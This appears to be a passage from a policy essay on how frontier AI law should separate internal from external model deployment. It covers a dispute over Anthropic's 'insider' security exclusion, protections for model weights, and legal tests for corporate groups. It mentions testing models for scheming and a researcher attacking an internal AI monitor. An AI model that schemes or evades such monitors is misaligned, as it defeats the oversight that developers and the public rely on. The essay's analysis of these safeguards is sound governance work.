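Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added privately that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the criticism.

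Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, made a similar argument in public. He counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, whichever company employed them, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that insiders are difficult to protect against for the same reasons wherever they work, and that Anthropic has its own interest in keeping the group small and well vetted. He was mainly concerned about individual terrorists and small groups, and did not think theft by a cloud company added much to the risk at current capability levels.

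Habryka replied that nobody he had consulted outside Anthropic read "insider" that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka added that, under Karnofsky's definition, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive without breaking its policy, as long as the rival promised not to use them.

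The wording of the policy favours Habryka. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders on May 14, 2025, in what Anthropic (2026) calls a minor revision. It explained the change by referring to the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model, and most readers would take that to mean Anthropic's own. A commenter on Habryka's post searched a well-known report on securing model weights and found that its examples of insider threats were almost always employees. The policy also required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which suggests that hosting did not lower the standard.

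A developer may also fail to vet outsiders well. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used Claude through Anthropic's human feedback platforms while its filters against help with biological weapons were off. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without adequate screening. These people could use the models but did not hold the weights, and cloud companies may screen their data-centre staff much more strictly.

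Karnofsky later narrowed his position. He had associated sophisticated insiders with people authorised to access the weights, and he was not sure why the policy referred to "systems that process" them. On that reading, Anthropic had promised to withstand attacks by host employees who could physically reach the machines but had no such authorisation, and his impression was that it could. This left a factual disagreement over whether someone with physical access to a machine can extract the weights. Outsiders cannot settle that without details of Anthropic's hosting arrangements, so Habryka's accusation of a breach remains unproven.

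### Whom technical protections keep out

One commenter defended the cloud companies by pointing to Nitro, the hardware and software beneath AWS's rented machines. Amazon designed Nitro so that none of its staff can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often succeeded. He also noted that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to do to resist such attackers, which suggested to him that data centres were not yet taking those measures.

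Nitro keeps Amazon's staff out of machines that a customer rents, but on Bedrock, Amazon's own team owns the accounts that contain the models, so that team is in the customer's position. Amazon designed newer Bedrock software, called Mantle, to keep its operators out as well, but Amazon also writes and updates it.

Confidential computing encrypts a model's memory while the model runs and releases the keys only to approved software. Like the other protections, it keeps out only some people.

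| Protection | Whom it is meant to keep out | Who might still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | Someone who steals a disk or a file | Anyone who can use the keys |
| Nitro, on rented machines | AWS staff who manage the machines | The developer's own staff, and perhaps a team that tampers with the hardware |
| Confidential computing | The host's administrators and other customers | Whoever approves the software, and perhaps a team that tampers with the hardware |
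| Anthropic's access rules | Outsiders with stolen passwords, and an employee acting alone | Two employees acting together, or a host that bypasses its own controls |

Anthropic's February report describes the rules for access to its model weights. A second employee must approve any request for access, and only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to the systems that contain the weights. Other rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. Anthropic enforces that restriction with the cloud platform's tools, so it relies on the host to make them work as described.

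### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and no longer contains the list of attackers that Habryka relied on. Anthropic had found that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid. It now promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections and to publish regular Risk Reports on its models and safeguards.

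Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt major cloud companies, choose a word other than "insider", or at least define it. Anthropic has not clearly done any of these. Its February Risk Report repeats the old definition of sophisticated insiders, which does not specify who employs them. Its summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3, the last of which took effect on May 26, mention no change on this.

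The new policy does task Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer with reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review could cover a hosting agreement. The public may learn little about the result, because Anthropic may redact details of the organisations it works with from its Risk Reports.

Anthropic recommends industry-wide standards for more dangerous models but does not commit to meeting them alone. It recommends that, once AI can greatly accelerate research, a developer show that even "malicious employees and other insiders" with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not specify whether these insiders include a cloud host's staff.

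Anthropic also recommends that developers protect their weights against the strongest attackers, except that companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Google and Microsoft both host Claude and build frontier models. If they joined such a regime, Anthropic could meet this standard without being able to stop either of them from taking Claude's weights.

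## Ways to draw the boundary, tested on one example

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the state laws' threshold for a frontier model, and keeps it unreleased. A parent company owns 60 per cent of the developer, an investor owns 27 per cent and the founders own the rest. The developer then shares the model, or at least its weights, with four other companies:

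- The parent's engineers use the model for everyday programming. They send requests through the developer's interface, and the weights stay on the developer's machines.
- A sister company that makes medical scanners runs its own copy of the weights to write control software. The parent owns all of its shares.
- The investor, a software company with no power over the developer's board, has a licence. Its engineers use the developer's interface to build the investor's own products.
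- A cloud host stores an encrypted backup of the weights. Only the developer has the keys.

Whether each recipient is internal or external depends on the test that a law or safety framework uses. The table applies five tests to the same facts.

| Test | Parent | Sister company | Investor | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate legal entity | External, as it is another company | External, as it is another company | External, as it is another company | External, as it is another company |
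| Common control | Internal, as it controls the developer | Internal, as it has the same parent | External, as 27 per cent gives it no control here | External, as its owners are unrelated |
| Custody of the weights | Internal, as the weights stay with the developer | External, as it has a copy | Internal, as the weights stay with the developer | External, as it has a copy |
| The developer's own personnel | External, as the users work for the parent | External, as the users work for the sister company | External, as the users work for the investor | Internal, as the model is available to nobody there |
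| Actual ability to use the model | External, as its staff can send requests | External, as it can run its copy | External, as its staff can send requests | Internal, as it cannot decrypt its copy |

The last two tests give the same answers only because the host has no keys. If the host had the keys but had promised never to run the model, its staff would still have no permission to use it. The arrangement would then be internal under the personnel test and external under the ability test.

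### Ownership and employment

The entity test is the easiest to apply, since checking a company register settles most cases. It is also crude, because a host that cannot open its copy counts the same as an investor whose engineers use the model every day. The parent could get round the test by moving its engineers onto the developer's payroll or by merging the sister company into the developer. After a merger, the scanner programmers would go on using the same copy of the model in the same place, but their use would count as internal. However, the developer would also take on the sister company's debts and any lawsuits over faulty scanners, so a group would be unlikely to merge two companies just to avoid a report.

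Under the control test, the developer could give the model to every employee of the parent and the sister company, and all of that use would count as internal. The test still burdens the host for no good reason. Companies would restructure according to whether they are better off inside the group or outside it. If only external access requires a public report, the developer and the investor have a reason to create control, for example through a contract that lets the investor choose most of the directors. If being in the group brings extra duties or shared liability, the investor will keep its stake below the level that gives it control.

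Legislators also have to decide how much ownership amounts to control. American banking law treats anyone with 25 per cent of any class of a bank's voting shares as controlling the bank. Under that rule, the investor would count as part of the group if its 27 per cent stake carried votes, and its use of the model would become internal. A low threshold imposes duties on more owners when control creates those duties, but it exempts more owners when control makes a recipient internal.

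The personnel test is sensible in that a developer can vet, instruct and dismiss its own staff. But employment is easy to rearrange, and the developer could sign part-time contracts with 2,000 of the parent's engineers, who would go on doing the parent's work. Read strictly, the test would also count a security specialist's access as external if the parent lent her to the developer for a month, even if she sat with the developer's team and followed its rules. A better test would be who directs the work.

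### Possession and use

The custody test gives the strangest results in the table. The host counts as external even though it can't use its backup, while the investor's whole engineering department counts as internal. A company could avoid the test by keeping the weights in its own custody and providing all access through an interface.

Custody still matters for security because the developer can close the parent's accounts but cannot switch off a copy of the model stolen from the sister company. Custody is therefore a good basis for rules on protecting weights, but a poor one for deciding when a model has been deployed.

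The ability test separates the three companies that can use the model from the one that cannot. It has to build on one of the other tests to determine who counts as external, because the developer's own staff can use the model too. It also covers only use of the model, not use of its output. The sister company could give up its copy and email its programming tasks to ten engineers at the developer, who would enter them into the model and send back the code. To prevent this, a law could treat running the model on another company's instructions as giving that company access.

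It can also be hard to prove what a recipient can do, as in the unresolved dispute over physical access to Claude's weights. A workable rule would have to cover what a recipient can do with its ordinary permissions and tools, and leave exceptional attacks to the security rules. The test could also burden a company needlessly if a few staff had accounts they never used, though closing those accounts would solve that.

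The ability test fits these facts best for a disclosure rule, provided "external" means outside the developer's legal entity. It covers the people who could misuse the model or come to depend on it, and leaves out a host that only stores a file. A developer can avoid the other tests by changing a contract or moving a server, but to avoid this one it would have to end the recipient's access or do the recipient's work itself.

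### Two models from European law

Legislators could use the definition of "third party" in Article 4(10) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is an organisation that handles the data on the controller's behalf. A third party is anyone other than the controller, the processor, the person whom the data describe, and people authorised to handle the data "under the direct authority" of the controller or processor.

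The definition has no exception for companies in the same group. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, has confirmed in guidelines that a group company is a third party unless it is the controller or processor. The GDPR defines a "group of undertakings", but for other purposes.

If we treat the developer in the example as the controller, the host would resemble a processor, because it stores the weights on the developer's instructions. The parent, the sister company and the investor would be third parties, because they use the model for their own purposes. The borrowed specialist would be an insider, because she works under the developer's direct authority. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts deciding for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. By analogy, a host that began running the model for its own research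 would no longer be only a host.

A law can treat group companies as separate and still let them work together. Recital 48 of the GDPR recognises that they may have a legitimate interest in sharing personal data for internal administration. They still need a legal basis for doing so, and common ownership alone is not enough. An AI law could likewise allow transfers within a group while requiring the developer to account for them.

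EU competition law can instead treat a group as one "undertaking". In *Viho* (1996), the Court of Justice did so because the subsidiaries had no real freedom to decide their own conduct. Companies without that freedom do not compete with one another, so the test makes sense for competition law. In the example, it would probably make the parent internal. The host would be external, and so would the investor unless it had decisive influence over the developer. A minority shareholder can have such influence if its rights go beyond those that minority shareholders normally have.

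The sister company's status is less certain. In *Sumal* (2021), the Court explained that one parent can belong to several economic units, each combining it with different subsidiaries depending on the activity. A scanner maker might therefore be in a different unit from a company that trains AI models.

Companies that count as one undertaking also share responsibility. Under *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court presumes that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares exercises decisive influence over it, so the parent can be fined for what the subsidiary did. *Sumal* allows a victim to claim damages from a subsidiary for its parent's infringement if the subsidiary's business is connected with that infringement. A corporate group that wanted its use of a model to count as internal could hardly object to equivalent terms, under which the parent would be liable for the developer's failures and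 fines would be based on the whole group's revenue.

The GDPR combines the two approaches. It treats group companies separately when they share data, but bases its maximum fines on the whole group's turnover. A law on frontier models could do the same, so that a group could not hide a transfer or reduce its maximum fine by splitting into small companies.

### Proposals that depend less on the boundary

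The status of unreleased models will matter more if fewer models reach the market. ARI (2026), an American AI policy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. A developer that cannot sell a model has more reason to use it within its corporate group. ARI also notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, so Congress has several drafts it could use to settle the definition.

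Kwon and Casper set out several options without choosing one. Duties could depend on what a system does, for instance whether an organisation relies on it for consequential work, whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The sister company's use would qualify on the first ground, whoever owned the company. A regulator would have to rely on the developer's own account for much of this. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to verify, but it might not correspond to risk. In the example, the developer would also need usage figures from the sister company's own machines.

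They also suggest that new capabilities, new high-stakes uses or patterns of incidents could trigger a fresh assessment. Giving the model to another company could be another trigger. For enforcement, they mention fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on external deployment until a company shows that its internal use complies. Like the ban in the federal bill, this ban would have little effect on a developer that never planned a release.

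*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by how a model is used, rather than by whether the developer has exclusive access. A model is internally deployed if it is used for "privileged tasks" that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure, such as training models, generating training data or evaluating safety. This includes models the public can buy, because the same concerns about autonomy and oversight arise. The paper treats "unreleased models" as a separate category.

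This definition works well for the developer's own laboratory but less well for its affiliates. If the parent's engineers used the model to maintain the developer's training software, they would be doing a privileged task, even though they work for another company. Using it to write software for medical scanners would not qualify. Charnock and colleagues expect that a developer will almost always use an unreleased model for privileged tasks too, so the model will be covered anyway. But a report limited to those tasks could leave out the sister company. Their list of disclosures includes the approximate number and seniority of employees with access, and a law could extend this to every company whose staff can use the model.

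Stix and colleagues recommend levels of access instead of a single boundary around the company. Before anyone uses a new system internally, a team within the developer would test it, particularly for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. A separate oversight board would then decide whether to allow internal deployment, who could use the system and for what. Security researchers with clearance might have full access, while product and sales staff had little or none. Under this approach, a cleared engineer at the parent company could reasonably have more access than a salesperson at the developer.

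The board would matter most when the parent company wanted access. The developer's managers would find it hard to refuse a company that can replace them, but outside experts or government officials would be freer to refuse. Stix and colleagues prefer an external board because it is independent, but concede that it may not help if others can overrule or disband it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the most thorough case for regulating the company instead of the model, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold but outperformed many frontier models at coding. Some risks, such as a failure to vet staff or to guard a valuable research method, do not come from any particular model. They therefore suggest,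 as an illustration, a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

Such a developer might have to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any system it was "training, storing, or deploying". In the example, the developer would have to report on the unreleased model even if it had not shared it, and nobody would need to decide whether the latest version was a new model. The proposal does not settle the status of affiliates, but it reduces the harm from getting that status wrong.

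A corporate group could avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among its companies. If the developer spent $700 million on research and the parent spent another $400 million through a different subsidiary, neither would pass $1 billion, although together they would. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with such avoidance. Courts can disregard a company's separate existence when its owners abuse it, and American labour law can treat several companies as one employer based on shared operations, management, control of labour relations and ownership. They add that an evasive restructuring would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. Their reply is plausible for a company set up to split a budget, but less convincing for a scanner manufacturer that the group has owned for twenty years and that now wants to use the model.

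### Carrying the safeguards by contract

Whatever the legal definition, a developer can make its safeguards a condition of access. Under the GDPR, a controller must have a binding contract with each processor that covers instructions, confidentiality, security, audits and the deletion or return of data. A processor that brings in another firm must impose the same obligations on it. A developer could use similar terms, adapted to what each recipient has:

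| Recipient | Safeguards | Logging | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | The developer's filters apply to every request, and only named staff have accounts | The developer logs requests and can suspend accounts | The parent reports misuse by its staff |
| Sister company | It must run the developer's filters with its copy, restrict access and delete the copy on request | It keeps logs that the developer can inspect | It reports theft, loss of control or deceptive behaviour within 24 hours |
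| Investor | As for the parent, with limits on using the answers to train its own models | The developer logs requests, but only its security staff can read the investor's confidential prompts | The investor reports misuse and any change in its own ownership |
| Cloud host | It may not decrypt, run or pass on the backup | It records who can reach the machines | It reports any break-in within 24 hours |

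The 24-hour limit would leave the developer time to meet the 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and Illinois. Stix and colleagues recommend technical controls that would support such terms, including request caps, audit logs, expiring access passes and separate networks. The developer can impose most of these itself on companies that use its interface. But the developer would have to trust the sister company to apply them, or refuse to give it a copy of the model.

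The contract with the parent is the weakest, even though the parent's use is technically the easiest to control. A developer will rarely sue its majority owner, and the owner can appoint directors who will waive the terms. A regulator normally can't enforce a private contract. To remedy this, the developer could promise in its published safety framework to give nobody access without these terms. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the state could then penalise a developer that made an exception for its parent.

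Data protection law also offers a stronger version, called binding corporate rules, for groups that send personal data to members outside the EU. A regulator approves the rules, every participating company and its employees must follow them, and a member in the EU accepts liability for breaches by members elsewhere. A law on frontier models could let a group treat its use of an unreleased model as internal if it met similar conditions. The group would have a simpler procedure, and the regulator would know which companies had the model and which one was liable for breaches.

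### The case against a wide definition

A wide definition of deployment would make developers report transfers to affiliates, and it is hard to estimate how much work that would take. Charnock and colleagues did not calculate the staff time their proposed disclosures would need. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer compiles an inventory of its internal models, and they expect later reports to reuse evaluations and summaries the developer already produces. They propose an update every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If a system's risks had barely changed, its report could mostly reaffirm the previous one.

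That estimate assumes one developer examining its own use. An inventory that also covered the parent, the sister company and the investor would cost more, particularly if their computer systems differed. The developer could limit the expense by reporting once on the model and adding only the facts that differ for each recipient.

Reporting could also delay defensive work. If the sister company discovers that hackers can break into its scanners, and the unreleased model can find the flaw within hours, nobody would want hospitals to wait for a risk report. A law could allow immediate access for urgent security repairs and require a short notice within a few days. The exception would need a time limit, because a company could describe almost any programming as making software safer. When the work is planned, the report need not cause much delay, as with Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos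 Preview.

Companies will probably object most strongly that reports reveal unreleased products. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of a model's origins or computing budget could tell competitors about a new training run well before release. If a report showed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, rivals might speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to regulators and auditors first, publishing only general summaries, and releasing information about a model's origins after a short delay. The delay is harder to set for a model that will never go on sale, because there is no launch date to end it, so the law would need to set a fixed period.

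Disclosure can discourage a company from looking for problems, because it may then have to report what it finds. Confidential review reduces this pressure but means the public must rely on the reviewer. There is some evidence that outside review is practical. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment published in May 2026. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

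Under a wide definition, reporting requirements can therefore still differ by recipient. The developer could notify the regulator confidentially when it gave the model to the parent or the sister company, if both had accepted binding safeguards, and publish a report when it gave the model to the investor. Neither would be required for the host as long as it had no keys. This would protect most commercial secrets, but the public would not learn of a model that stayed within the group, however many people there used it. Requiring the developer to publish once the model passed a set number of users or length of use would partly address this.
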